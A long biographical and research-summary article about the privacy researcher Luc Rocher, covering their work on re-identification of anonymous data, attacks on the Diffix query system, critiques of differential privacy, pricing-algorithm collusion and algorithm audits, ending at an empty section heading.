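# Luc Rocher: from privacy research at UCLouvain to the Oxford Internet Institute

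## Who is Luc Rocher, and how did they come to Oxford?

Luc Rocher (they/them) is an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. They lead the Synthetic Society Lab there and hold a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder. Rocher became known in 2019 for a paper with Hendrickx and de Montjoye, *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, which showed how reliably an outsider can find a particular person in supposedly anonymous data.

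Rocher studied computer science and information architecture at the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon. They also mention visits to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 and 2015 in the Imperial College London profile *Luc Rocher*. They then did a doctorate at the Université catholique de Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium, on a fellowship from the national research fund, the F.R.S.-FNRS. After completing it in December 2019, Rocher was a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London, in the Data Science Institute and the Computational Privacy Group.

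Rocher moved to Oxford as a lecturer in October 2021. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Luc Rocher*, they directed the doctoral programme in social data science in 2023 and 2024, became a senior research fellow in January 2025 and became an associate professor in July 2025, the latest post listed. The institute also lists them as a fellow of Kellogg College, Oxford, and of Imperial's Data Science Institute.

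### Personal and anonymous data

Most of Rocher's work before Oxford concerned when data about people become anonymous. De-identification means removing or altering details in a dataset so that its records no longer link to named people. A hospital might delete names, reduce birth dates to years and release records for only a sample of its patients. Re-identification means matching a de-identified record to the person it describes, usually with the help of facts from other sources. In pseudonymous data, codes replace names, but the records can still be traced to people and data protection law still applies.

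The distinction matters legally in Europe. Rocher's doctoral thesis, *Anonymization in the 21st Century* (2019), described the law at the time. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers information about any identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information, which a company can pass on without asking for consent. Wrongly declaring a dataset anonymous therefore removes the legal protection of everyone in it, and they may never find out. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, had set three conditions for anonymity: nobody can single out an individual in the data, link records about the same individual, or infer information about them.

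These conditions are hard to meet because details that are harmless alone, such as a postcode, date of birth and gender, often identify a person when combined. American health privacy law lists 18 identifiers, from names to fingerprints. European regulators chose an open definition, which covers more cases but leaves the holder of the data to work out whether identification is possible. What counts as personal data also changes over time. IP addresses were long considered non-personal, until the European Court of Justice ruled that they can be personal data because a website or internet provider may be able to identify the user by combining them with other records.

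Rocher gave examples of data wrongly labelled anonymous. In 2016 journalists obtained the browsing histories of more than three million Germans, which the maker of the browser extension Web of Trust had sold as anonymous. The journalists re-identified public officials and could see medical information and sexual preferences. A year later the data company Alteryx accidentally put online a file covering 123 million American households, with 248 attributes including street addresses. Alteryx maintained afterwards that the file was anonymous.

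### A doctorate between Louvain and London

Rocher's advisers were Julien Hendrickx at UCLouvain and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye at Imperial College London. De Montjoye took his doctorate at MIT under Alex "Sandy" Pentland and then worked at Harvard. PETRAS, a British research programme on connected devices, lists computational privacy, information security and the modelling of behavioural data among his interests. He headed the Computational Privacy Group, which Rocher later joined as a postdoc, and Imperial's *Team* page now lists him as a full professor and director of its AI Security and Privacy Lab. In 2013 he and other colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a phone dataset. Much of Rocher's later work builds on this result.

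Hendrickx's part shows mainly in the publications. Rocher named five as sources of the thesis. De Montjoye co-wrote all five, and Hendrickx co-wrote two, a 2017 article on artificial intelligence and privacy and the 2019 re-identification study. Rocher worked in both Louvain-la-Neuve and London as a doctoral student, giving both UCLouvain and Imperial as affiliations and thanking colleagues in both cities in the thesis. Belgian money paid for the fellowship.

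The thesis, for a doctorate in engineering sciences, is dated 20 December 2019. Both advisers sat on the jury, along with François-Xavier Standaert of UCLouvain, Renaud Lambiotte of Oxford and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven. Roland Keunings of UCLouvain chaired it.

It criticizes a practice that researchers in the field call "release-and-forget", which means removing names from a dataset, handing out copies, and treating the privacy problem as solved. Rocher began with the usual measures of anonymity and their gaps. The best known, k-anonymity, requires each person's recorded characteristics to match at least *k* records. Suppose three records in a medical dataset fit Bob, and all three show an HIV diagnosis. Nobody can tell which record is his, but anyone who knows he is in the dataset has learned his diagnosis.

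In the middle of the thesis, Rocher builds statistical models of re-identification. One estimates how likely a match is to be correct when the attacker sees only a fraction of the population. Another uses a few summary statistics, so a regulator could judge a data collection without obtaining the data. The last part covers systems that release statistics but withhold individual records. Rocher thought these systems were the better approach, but showed that they also leak information when their designers rely on untested safeguards.

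None of this is an argument against using personal data. Rocher ended by recommending that the privacy industry publish its methods and software so that others can test them, and protect any sensitive database with several layers of defence, including audits of who queried what. Throughout, Rocher compared privacy protection to computer security, where engineers expect to find and repair faults for as long as a system runs.

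### Phone records: a toolbox and four ways to share

The first publication listed in Rocher's thesis was a piece of software. Phone companies keep metadata on every call and text (who contacted whom, when, and through which antenna), and researchers had used these records to predict people's age, literacy and likelihood of repaying a loan. Each team wrote its own code to turn the raw records into usable measures, and small choices about thresholds or missing data were lost from one paper to the next. The open-source toolbox *bandicoot* (de Montjoye, Rocher and Pentland, 2016) provided a standard way to compute more than 1,442 such measures, covering a person's phone habits, movements and social network.

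Bandicoot summarises calls week by week. If someone's calls average 28 seconds in the first week, 134 in the second and 51 in the third, it reports the mean of those averages, 71 seconds, and their spread, 45.5. It could process a million users in under nine hours, or 39 hours with the network measures. The phone companies Orange and Telenor used it, as did the World Food Programme. In the thesis, Rocher also treated the toolbox as a privacy measure, because an analyst who receives summaries has less to match against a person than one who receives the full trail of calls, though re-identification remains possible. The thesis dates this work to a stay at MIT in 2016, a year later than the visits on the Imperial profile, but the journal received the paper in November 2015, which fits the earlier dates better.

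Two years later, Rocher co-wrote a paper on how to give outsiders access to mobile phone data. Researchers had failed to get such data in time during the Ebola crisis, and privacy was one of the main reasons. In response, *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) proposed four models for sharing it. The paper had 21 authors, whose affiliations included phone companies, UN bodies and universities. The models are meant for work that needs only aggregate results, such as tracking population movements after a disaster, and not for advertising or credit decisions about individuals.

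| Model | What the outside user gets | Main privacy threat | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | A transformed copy of the records, under contract | Re-identification with outside location data | Early exploration by a small or medium-sized group of moderately trusted users |
| Pre-computed indicators and synthetic data | Statistics, or artificial records that imitate the real ones | Exposure of sensitive facts about a group, such as a minority | Open release of well-established measures |
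| Remote access | A secure connection to data that stay with the operator | Re-identification of one targeted person | Near real-time work by highly trusted users |
| Question-and-answer | Answers to queries, with no view of the records | A break-in at the server | Formalised use by medium to large numbers of users |

The four differ mainly in how much control the operator keeps. Once an operator has handed over a copy, it cannot take it back, and protection depends on how well it transformed the records beforehand. With remote access or a question-and-answer system, the operator can still log activity, check what leaves the server and cut off a user. De Montjoye and colleagues called none of the four a complete solution. They rated the risk that someone could extract personal information through a question-and-answer system as moderate, provided that the system had several layers of defence.

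### The Diffix study

Rocher and two colleagues at Imperial, Andrea Gadotti and Florimond Houssiau, tested Diffix, a commercial question-and-answer system. Aircloak developed the system with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Diffix sits between an analyst and a database and adds random noise to every count it returns. Analysts have long been able to remove this kind of noise by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. To prevent this, Diffix's designers made the noise "sticky", so that an identical question always gets an identical answer. They therefore allowed unlimited questions, and they presented the results as anonymous under European law.

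Part of the noise, however, depended on which people matched the question, and so it carried information about them. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, exploited this on four real-world datasets. They could infer a private attribute for at least 93% of the people in them, with an accuracy between 93.3% and 97.1%, using a median of 304 questions per person. A cap on questions would not have solved the problem, because a version of the attack that used at most 32 questions per person still worked for 55.4% of people, with 91.7% accuracy. The attacker had to know that the target was in the database and already have several facts about them, an assumption that is standard in this research and plausible for a colleague or an insurer.

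Gadotti, Houssiau and Rocher contributed equally to the study, and Gadotti and Rocher presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. The team concluded that Diffix alone did not meet the Working Party's condition on inference. Aircloak then described a fix on its blog. Rocher acknowledged that it might stop both attacks, but pointed out that Aircloak had published no technical document and that the fix added another data-dependent measure, which was the source of the original problem.

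### From Imperial to Oxford

As a postdoc, Rocher turned some of this research into a public tool, the Observatory of Anonymity. On this interactive website, which covers 89 countries, visitors can see which details make them easier to re-identify, and researchers can test how anonymous their datasets are. The paper on it dates from 2021, according to the publication list in Rankless' *Luc Rocher*. Rocher still leads the project.

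The other work from these years examined differential privacy, which many researchers consider the proper remedy for leaks like those in Diffix. It mathematically guarantees that a system's output would look nearly the same with or without any one person's record. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how similar the outputs must be, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is in the data, the output can raise that probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

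In 2019 Aleix Bassolas and colleagues, including Google staff, published a study of cities based on the movements of 300 million Google Maps users. They set ε at 0.66, which limits an attacker's chance of guessing correctly to about 66%, and reported that an attacker could do at best roughly 16 percentage points better than a random guess. In *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) objected that this figure holds only for a person who contributes a single trip. Each further trip gives the attacker another clue, and in the worst case the ε values add up. Seventy different trips in a week would bring the total to 46.2, which raises the limit to practically 100%.

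They also simulated the attack on a separate set of phone records. Three different trips in a week were enough to give the attacker 70.5% certainty. One of the three authors found 32 different trips in a typical week of his own Google Maps history, which put the attacker's certainty at 95.4%.

In *Reply to: On the difficulty of achieving differential privacy in practice*, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) accepted that the 16% figure does not hold for the dataset as a whole. It describes only how much an attacker can learn about whether a person made one particular journey in one particular week, and they agreed that they should have been more specific. They still defended the data, arguing that their map squares of about 1.3 square kilometres would merge some of the 32 trips, and that no real attacker knows everyone's records in advance, as the simulated one does. Houssiau and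 colleagues had themselves called that attacker probably unrealistic where the data go only to trusted researchers. The critique therefore refutes the guarantee as published, but it does not establish that anyone could have found a person in Google's data.

Rocher had been at Oxford for three months when the exchange appeared in January 2022. They returned to the question in a 2024 review, *Anonymization*, written with Gadotti, Houssiau, de Montjoye and Ana-Maria Cretu. The group reached a similar view of the field as a whole: most uses of differential privacy they knew of do not formally guarantee protection against every attack, though a growing body of research suggests that the method may protect people well in practice.

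## How easily can a person be found in anonymous data?

Organisations that publish anonymous records seldom publish everyone's. The US Census Bureau releases detailed records for 1% of its ten-yearly census, and a dataset Netflix published for a competition covered fewer than 10% of its users. Some companies and statisticians think this protects people, because nobody can be sure that a record matching someone doesn't belong to another person with the same characteristics. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, critics made this objection to an earlier study of credit card records by de Montjoye and others. They pointed out that 90% of the people in a small sample can be unique even when less than 1% of the population is.

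In their 2019 paper, Rocher and colleagues challenged this defence. They imagined a Californian health insurer that publishes de-identified records on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. An employer finds exactly one record with the gender, birth date and ZIP code of an employee, John Doe, who has told colleagues that he has breast cancer. The record also describes a failed treatment. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers. Rocher and colleagues wanted to calculate how likely it is that the record belongs to someone else.

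### From a sample to a probability

Their method first estimates how common each value of each attribute is, such as how many people live in a given ZIP code. Even a small sample is enough to do this fairly well. But the sample cannot directly show how common a whole combination of values is, because most combinations are so rare that they appear in it once or not at all.

The method estimates the combinations with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that handles the frequency of each attribute's values separately from the links between attributes. It ranks the values of each attribute and spreads them along a bell curve, so that a common value takes up a wide stretch and a rare one a narrow stretch. It then joins the bell curves into one many-dimensional bell curve, with one correlation for each pair of attributes, so fifteen attributes need only 105. The method chooses each correlation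 so that the model reproduces how strongly the two attributes are linked in the sample.

Every combination of values now corresponds to a box inside the joint curve, and the share of the curve within the box is the probability *p* that a random person has that combination. In a population of *n* people, each of the other *n* − 1 fails to match with probability 1 − *p*. The uniqueness of the record, the probability that nobody else shares it, is therefore

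ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

A match can be right even when the record is not unique. If two other people share John Doe's details, the employer still has one chance in three. Averaging over every possible number of such doubles gives the correctness, the probability that the match is the right person:

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

Neither formula includes the size of the published sample. A smaller sample makes *p* harder to estimate but does not change how many people in the population share someone's details.

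### Governor Weld

Rocher and colleagues applied the method to the best-known case in the field. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of William Weld, governor of Massachusetts, from his ZIP code, date of birth and gender. The model gives Weld a uniqueness, ξ, of 0.58. When *p* is tiny and *n* is large, ξ is almost exactly e^(−np), so *np*, the expected number of other people with the same three details, is about 0.545. The correctness is (1 − 0.58) / 0.545, or about 0.77.

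Sweeney's match therefore had a 77% chance of being right on those three facts alone. That leaves some room for the doubts of sceptics such as Daniel Barth-Jones, who re-examined the case in 2012. But Weld had five children, and if the medical records had included that number, the chance would have risen to 99.8%. On the same four attributes, 79.4% of people in Massachusetts would have a uniqueness above 0.80.

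### How well the estimates hold up

Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 210 populations for which they already knew the correct answers. They built these populations by selecting different sets of attributes from five sources, including US census data, two surveys and a leaked Turkish civil register. The largest population had almost nine million people. They withheld most of the records from the model and compared its estimates with the correct answers.

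With a 1% sample, the model's estimate of the share of unique people was off by 4.1 percentage points on average. Judging individuals is harder, and 6.67% of the records that the model considered more than 95% likely to be unique were not (5.26% in the American data). Still, its predictions for individuals had a 39% lower error score than the best possible guess from the population average. Individual predictions matter because data holders often cite a low average as evidence of safety, although some people in the dataset may still be easy to find.

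The estimates assume that the published records are a random sample of the population or carry weights that correct for any bias. Hospital patients, for example, are not a random sample of a country's population. For such cases, Rocher and colleagues suggested training the model on census data first, which means an attacker needs a second source of data.

The paper became famous for the claim in its abstract that an attacker could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes. The figure is extrapolated to the whole country from a calculation for Massachusetts, which used a 5% census sample. It measures how many people have a unique combination of those attributes. To identify someone, an attacker would have to know all 15 facts about them, recorded in the same way as in the dataset. Nobody traced these people, but some of the press missed this.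 TechCentral.ie, for example, reported that 99.98% of Americans "were correctly re-identified".

### Objections and a rival estimator

Stephen Evans, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, criticised the paper's relevance to medicine on the day it appeared. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019), he accepted that people with many recorded attributes have unique combinations. But he objected that almost all the paper's examples include exact birth dates and postcodes, which British medical databases withhold from researchers. Those databases are also open only to approved researchers. He saw a much greater danger in public social media data. His objection limits where the result applies but does not dispute the mathematics, and the paper itself was aimed at release-and-forget.

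Other critics argue that careful processing can make data safe. After the credit card study, David Sánchez and colleagues published an example of a dataset they had successfully anonymised with k-anonymity. De Montjoye and Pentland replied in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* that this artificial dataset bore no resemblance to modern data with many details per person. Before this exchange, Narayanan and Felten (2014) had told defenders of de-identification in *No silver bullet* that there was no evidence it works in theory or in practice.

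Khaled El Emam, who has long worked on de-identifying health data, takes a more favourable view. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing*, which he wrote with Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), proposes an estimator that also uses a Gaussian copula but averages its result with that of a more flexible copula. In simulations, the estimator's median error stayed below five percentage points, though it was compared only with three older estimators and not with the 2019 method. El Emam and his colleagues consider uniqueness a poor measure of risk. If every person in a population has one double, nobody is unique, yet an attacker who picks one of the two will be right half the time.

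Correctness avoids that problem, since κ is one half in this example. The main disagreement is about how to use the number. Jiang and colleagues calculate an average for a whole dataset and consider it safe to share once the risk is low enough, commonly below 0.09. They processed 18,903 responses to a Canadian COVID-19 survey until the estimate fell to 0.0723. Rocher and colleagues read European law as protecting each person in a dataset, so a low average is not enough to show that someone with an unusual record is protected.

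### A scaling law for identification

The copula method needs a sample of the data and works only when the attacker's facts match the record exactly. Many newer techniques instead recognise people from a few places they visited, their writing style or a photograph. Researchers usually test these techniques on a small gallery, the set of people with whom the technique compares its target. Finding a face among five is much easier than finding it among a million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) develops an idea from Rocher's thesis into a way to predict how fast correctness falls as the gallery grows.

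They began with exact matching, where people with identical details form a group and each member of a group of four has a 25% chance of being the one an attacker picks correctly. The model describes these groups with a Pitman–Yor process, in which every new person either joins an existing group, more often a large one, or starts a new one. Two parameters control the outcome:

- Entropy (*h*) measures, in bits, how much information the attacker's facts carry on average.
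- Tail complexity (γ) measures how unevenly people are spread over the possible combinations. It is −1 when all combinations are equally common, about 0 when rare ones die out quickly, and 1 when there is a long tail of them.

According to a popular rule, 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 8.6 billion people. The rule works only if all combinations of answers are equally common. With 40 bits and a gallery of everyone on Earth, the model predicts a correctness of 99% when γ is 0 but only 45% when γ is 1.

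To use the law, a researcher measures correctness at two or more gallery sizes, finds the values of *h* and γ that fit best, and extends the curve. If a technique identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 people is about 21%. A technique that looks nearly perfect in a laboratory can therefore fail in a small town, and the researcher can predict this without collecting more data.

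Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 curves, using other researchers' published results for the machine-learning techniques. The table shows the typical error of the forecasts, in percentage points, when the measurements covered 1% or 10% of the final gallery.

| Type of matching | Example | Curves | Error from 1% | Error from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fixed census details | 400 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
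| Sparse | Four of the places someone visited | 18 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Robust (mostly machine learning) | Writing style, faces | 58 | 18.3 | 10.2 |

Older curve-fitting formulas were off by 9 to 26 points when applied to a 10% sample. Still, the mathematics behind the law covers only exact matching, because it assumes that each person has one fixed set of details. The four places an attacker knows someone visited can vary from one attack to the next, and two X-rays of the same patient differ. Rocher and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theoretical guarantee for these cases and relied on the law's fit to the data, which is weakest for machine learning.

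Their forecasts for the whole world call for more caution. Authorship recognition, measured on 500 writers, would quickly become unreliable beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Simple browser fingerprints, such as a device's time zone and installed fonts, would identify four billion devices with 75% accuracy, and one facial recognition system would find 62% of people alive from a single photograph. The last two forecasts are for populations hundreds or thousands of times larger than those measured. In the tests, forecasts for populations a thousand times larger than the sample were typically off by 23 to 33 points, although some of those samples were very small.

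The law also predicts only an average. A dataset in which only 5% of people can be identified correctly is still not anonymous, because those people can be found. A border control system that is right 99% of the time may keep making errors on the same minority of people.

### The UK Biobank leaks

The 2019 paper has more than 1,000 citations, according to Rocher's *Short Bio & Press Kit*. Rocher has continued to argue for the paper's conclusion. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the 2024 review in *Science Advances* found that traditional de-identification has significant limitations for modern data and called for a different approach.

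The argument soon had a practical example in UK Biobank, which holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly uploaded Biobank datasets to the code-sharing site GitHub by accident. One file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants. Biobank responded that the data were de-identified and that nobody had been re-identified against their will.

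In an April 2026 *BMJ* editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley accused Biobank of playing down the exposure. They cited the 2019 paper and noted that the *Guardian* had correctly identified a participant from two easily known facts. The Next Web reported Rocher's suggestion that a birthday and the date of one medical event might be enough to identify someone. Rocher and Morley also warned that researchers could lose access to data through carelessness. 1.5 million people had opted out of sharing their records before an earlier English scheme, Care.data, collapsed in 2016.

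The leaks weaken Evans's point about restricted access. Biobank approved its users, but until 2024 it let them download copies of the data, and it could no longer control access to a copy once someone had put it online.

Biobank data then appeared for sale on the Chinese site Alibaba, and UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's investigation, dated 1 June. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher noted that about 700 institutions had yet to confirm that they had deleted their downloads, and that no audit could recover files already online. Rocher recommended platforms such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data and the records stay inside the National Health Service.

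Others were more concerned about how new restrictions would affect research. John Danesh of Cambridge, a member of Biobank's Access Committee, stressed that no participants are known to have been re-identified because of the sale listing, and that limits on access delay discoveries that help patients. Louise Thomas of the University of Westminster warned that some imaging research could not be done on Biobank's secure platform. Danesh's statement is compatible with Rocher's, since Danesh was referring to known cases and Rocher to what the data make possible.

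### Did the research change British law?

According to Rocher's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute, their research on anonymisation "led to changes to the UK's Data Protection Bill". A speaker biography for CPDP, a data protection conference, has "Act" instead of "Bill". Parliamentary records support part of this claim.

The bill the government introduced in September 2017 made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. Researchers feared that this would outlaw studies like the one on Diffix. According to Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), the official record of the debate, Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the House of Lords on 22 November that she had spoken that day to the professor in Imperial's computational privacy group, presumably de Montjoye. She said the group had warned her that the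 clause could halve its work. In its reply, also in Hansard, the government acknowledged Imperial's concerns but argued that researchers could rely on a public interest defence.

Seven weeks later the government changed its position. On 10 January 2018 the minister, Lord Ashton, introduced a specific defence for people who test de-identification, as Hansard's *3rd sitting* (2018) shows. To use it, according to Out-Law's *Researchers to be free to test anonymisation measures*, researchers must intend no damage or distress, reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, and notify the regulator or the data holder without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. In the same debate, Lord Stevenson, for the opposition, welcomed the change but worried that the deadline was tight and that researchers might still have to defend themselves in court.

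Peers credited the academic community in general for the amendment. Imperial's group was clearly among those who pressed for it, and Rocher was then a doctoral student working partly at Imperial, but no one named them in either debate. The 2019 paper appeared 18 months after the amendment, so it cannot have contributed.

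## What does Rocher's group at Oxford study?

At Oxford, Rocher has extended their research from datasets to the algorithms that use them. Rocher's Synthetic Society Lab uses "synthetic society" to mean a world in which AI systems and other digital technologies increasingly shape social life, the economy and politics. According to *About the lab*, the group wants to make digital power visible to the public and to guide the development of accountable, sustainable and safe algorithms.

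The lab describes itself as independent of the technology companies it studies. The integrity statement on Rocher's Oxford Internet Institute profile lists their funders over the past five years, none of which is a technology company: UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, Innovate UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (the British data protection regulator), Oxford University Press's John Fell Fund and the Belgian F.R.S.-FNRS. The list omits the Royal Society, although Rocher acknowledges a grant from it in the gender study described below.

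### The fellowship

Rocher's Future Leaders Fellowship funds the lab. It was one of 68 fellowships, worth £104 million in total, that UKRI announced in July 2024. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher's fellowship is worth £2 million and runs from September 2024 to August 2028. The project's full title is *Stewardship of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Scientific Research and Policymaking*.

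Privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy and synthetic (artificial) data, let people analyse sensitive data while limiting what they can learn about any individual. The project studies how these methods affect the research that relies on them. Rocher (2024), in *Dr Luc Rocher among three Oxford recipients of UKRI Future Leaders Fellowships*, warned that they can distort data in unknown ways, for example if rare diseases disappear from a synthetic dataset. The fellowship also pays for a three-year postdoctoral post. The Synthetic Society Lab's advertisement for it, *3-Year Postdoctoral Researcher*, mentions building tools that show researchers whether the anonymised data they receive are good enough for rigorous work.

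### Members, teaching and conferences

In late May 2026 the lab listed twelve members besides Rocher. Alex Edmonds, a postdoctoral researcher, develops statistical methods with formal privacy guarantees. Among the doctoral students, Jorrit van Assen works on privacy-enhancing technologies and digital autonomy, Juliette Zaccour studies how AI changes access to data, and Yilun Xu studies how people and AI systems solve problems collectively. Andrew Bean tests AI systems with real users and led the group's work on benchmarks and on medical advice from chatbots. Lujain Ibrahim studies how language models affect people's thinking and relationships, and Sofia Hafner studies how developers' choices affect users. Ibrahim and Hafner led the group's study of warm chatbots.

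Two master's students, Teo Canmetin and Charlotte Peart, work on AI governance and language model evaluation. Francisco W. Kerche studies technology in the Global South. Yui Kondo designs interactive tools that let people see and contest how algorithms classify them. Louis Barclay, a technologist and campaigner, explains technology issues to the public.

Andrea Gadotti, who had tested Diffix with Rocher, was a postdoc in the lab before joining the European Commission. Blue Tiyavorabun, a research assistant, went to the digital rights network EDRi. Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, an intern, wrote a 2024 paper with Gadotti and Rocher on inferring private attributes from synthetic data and went on to a PhD at University College London. The lab does not say where its three other former members went.

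From 2022 to 2024 Rocher and Ana Valdivia taught a course on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Rocher also co-taught Python programming to social scientists who collect data from websites. Hafner, Ibrahim and van Assen belong to the doctoral programme in social data science that Rocher used to direct. In 2023 and 2024 Rocher was general chair of HotPETs, a meeting on new privacy technologies. In 2024 and 2025 they were an area chair for ACM FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

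### Pricing algorithms and collusion

Many online sellers let software set their prices. Economists had found in simulations that when all sellers use the same learning algorithm, prices can settle above the competitive level without any agreement. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) asked in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* whether one seller could cause this alone by manipulating a rival's algorithm. Arnaud Tournier, of Imperial College London, and Rocher contributed equally to the paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

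In their simulated market, two sellers offer the same product and repeatedly choose a price between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.04. One seller uses Q-learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which prices bring the most profit in the long run. Rocher and colleagues took three Q-learning algorithms from earlier research, trained each against a copy of itself, then fixed its strategy.

The other seller, the attacker, knows nothing about the rival at first. It tries different prices, records how the rival responds, and builds a map of every pair of prices the market can reach. It then searches the map for the most profitable repeating sequence of prices. Building the map took at most 1,753 rounds. Some Amazon sellers' algorithms change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day, so the same process might take only days on a real marketplace.

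If an attacker keeps all the gains and its rival's profits collapse, the rival will probably change its algorithm or switch it off. When Rocher and colleagues let both sides retrain in turn, profits slowly fell overall. The attacker can instead raise both sellers' profits, so that the rival has little reason to intervene. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion. The table shows the average profit per round.

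| How customers choose | Attacker exploits rival: attacker's profit | Attacker exploits rival: rival's profit | Adversarial collusion: profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buy from the cheaper seller | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| Same, but fewer buy as prices rise | 0.243 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| They prefer low prices but weigh other factors | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.255 |

The attacker gives up between 30% and 63% of its profit in return for a more stable arrangement, and customers pay more as a result. In an example with two hotels whose rooms cost €50 to provide, both end up charging €83, and 84 of 100 potential guests book. All 100 would book if the hotels charged €50, but the hotels would then earn nothing, so this comparison overstates the likely harm. The attack also worked with three sellers, though each additional seller makes the map much larger.

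Competition law may not cover this behaviour. European courts have given firms considerable freedom to set prices independently, and US Justice Department officials have suggested that algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement. But a European regulator might find a concerted practice if the rival knew about the manipulation and let it continue. Rocher and colleagues suggested that regulators could presume that programming an algorithm to maximise shared profits is unlawful unless the firm proves otherwise.

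The University of Oxford (2023) announcement of the study reported Rocher's view that widespread use of pricing algorithms puts the public at risk of such collusion. The simulations show that the attack can work, but not that any seller has tried it. They also assume that the rival's algorithm has stopped learning and that every customer sees the same price. Rocher's website describes the finding as collusion that arises "inadvertently", which fits the rival better than the attacker, who colludes on purpose.

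Werner (2025) later compared algorithms with human sellers in market experiments and found that markets can become more collusive when algorithms take over the pricing. With three sellers, this happened when most of them used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced. Nobody in the study set out to manipulate a rival, so it supports the general concern about pricing algorithms more than it supports Rocher's mechanism.

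### What auditors need and what they get

An algorithm audit is an outside investigation of how a deployed algorithm behaves and whom it affects. Auditors often struggle to get data. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The British government dropped a visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge but never released further information about it. In *Access Denied*, a study presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) examined what happens to an audit when the auditor gets only limited or altered data.

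Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on two American datasets. They trained one model on data from 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia to predict who would reoffend within three years. They trained another on data from 221,702 low-income New Yorkers to predict who had public health insurance. The auditor measured how far the predictions differed between racial groups, one of the simplest tasks in auditing. The team ran each audit with the full data, then degraded the data and checked whether the auditor would still reach the same conclusion. Because both models showed fairly small racial differences, the team also created strongly biased versions by reassigning people's race in the data.

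| What the auditor receives | A real audit with similar access | Main threats to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions per group | Dutch childcare allowance fraud detection, 2021 | Heavy noise combined with a small sample |
| Individual records with the model's predictions | ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, an American reoffending score, 2016 | Small samples, missing data, synthetic data |
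| Individual records and a description of the model, but no predictions | French family allowance fraud detection, 2023 | The same, plus errors in rebuilding the model |

The counts stayed useful even after the team added noise for differential privacy. With more than 5,000 records, ε could be as low as 0.05, which is very strong protection, while 1,000 records required about 0.5. But counts only show that groups fare differently, so an auditor who wants to know why needs individual records.

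With individual records, a small sample can reverse the finding. In the parole data, the original model disadvantaged Black people by about seven percentage points. But it appeared to disadvantage White people instead in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records, and in 25% of samples of 500. Missing columns are harder to notice than a small sample, because an auditor who has no list of the predictors cannot tell that any are gone. In the insurance data, removing just two or three of the least important predictors before querying the model made the estimates unreliable.

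Synthetic data did worst. The team tried four generators, including a Gaussian copula, the type of model Rocher had used in 2019 to estimate uniqueness. The synthetic data understated every disparity in the real data. One generator, PrivBayes, made strongly biased models look fair. An organisation could therefore share synthetic data, appear cooperative and still conceal discrimination. The consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit already present synthetic data as a tool for audits.

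Rocher's earlier research showed that removing names from data is not enough to protect people, and this study shows that stronger protection can make data useless for checking an algorithm. Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish noisy counts and give auditors secure access to detailed, real records. They argue that the GDPR allows this because it requires personal data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms but does not cover most algorithms in public services.

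Real audits may well be less reliable than the simulated ones, because the simulated auditor always knew people's race and actual outcomes, and faced only one main problem with the data at a time. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions and comparisons between two groups. Its warning about synthetic data is based on four generators and two datasets, so a better generator might do less damage.

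### How language models encode gender

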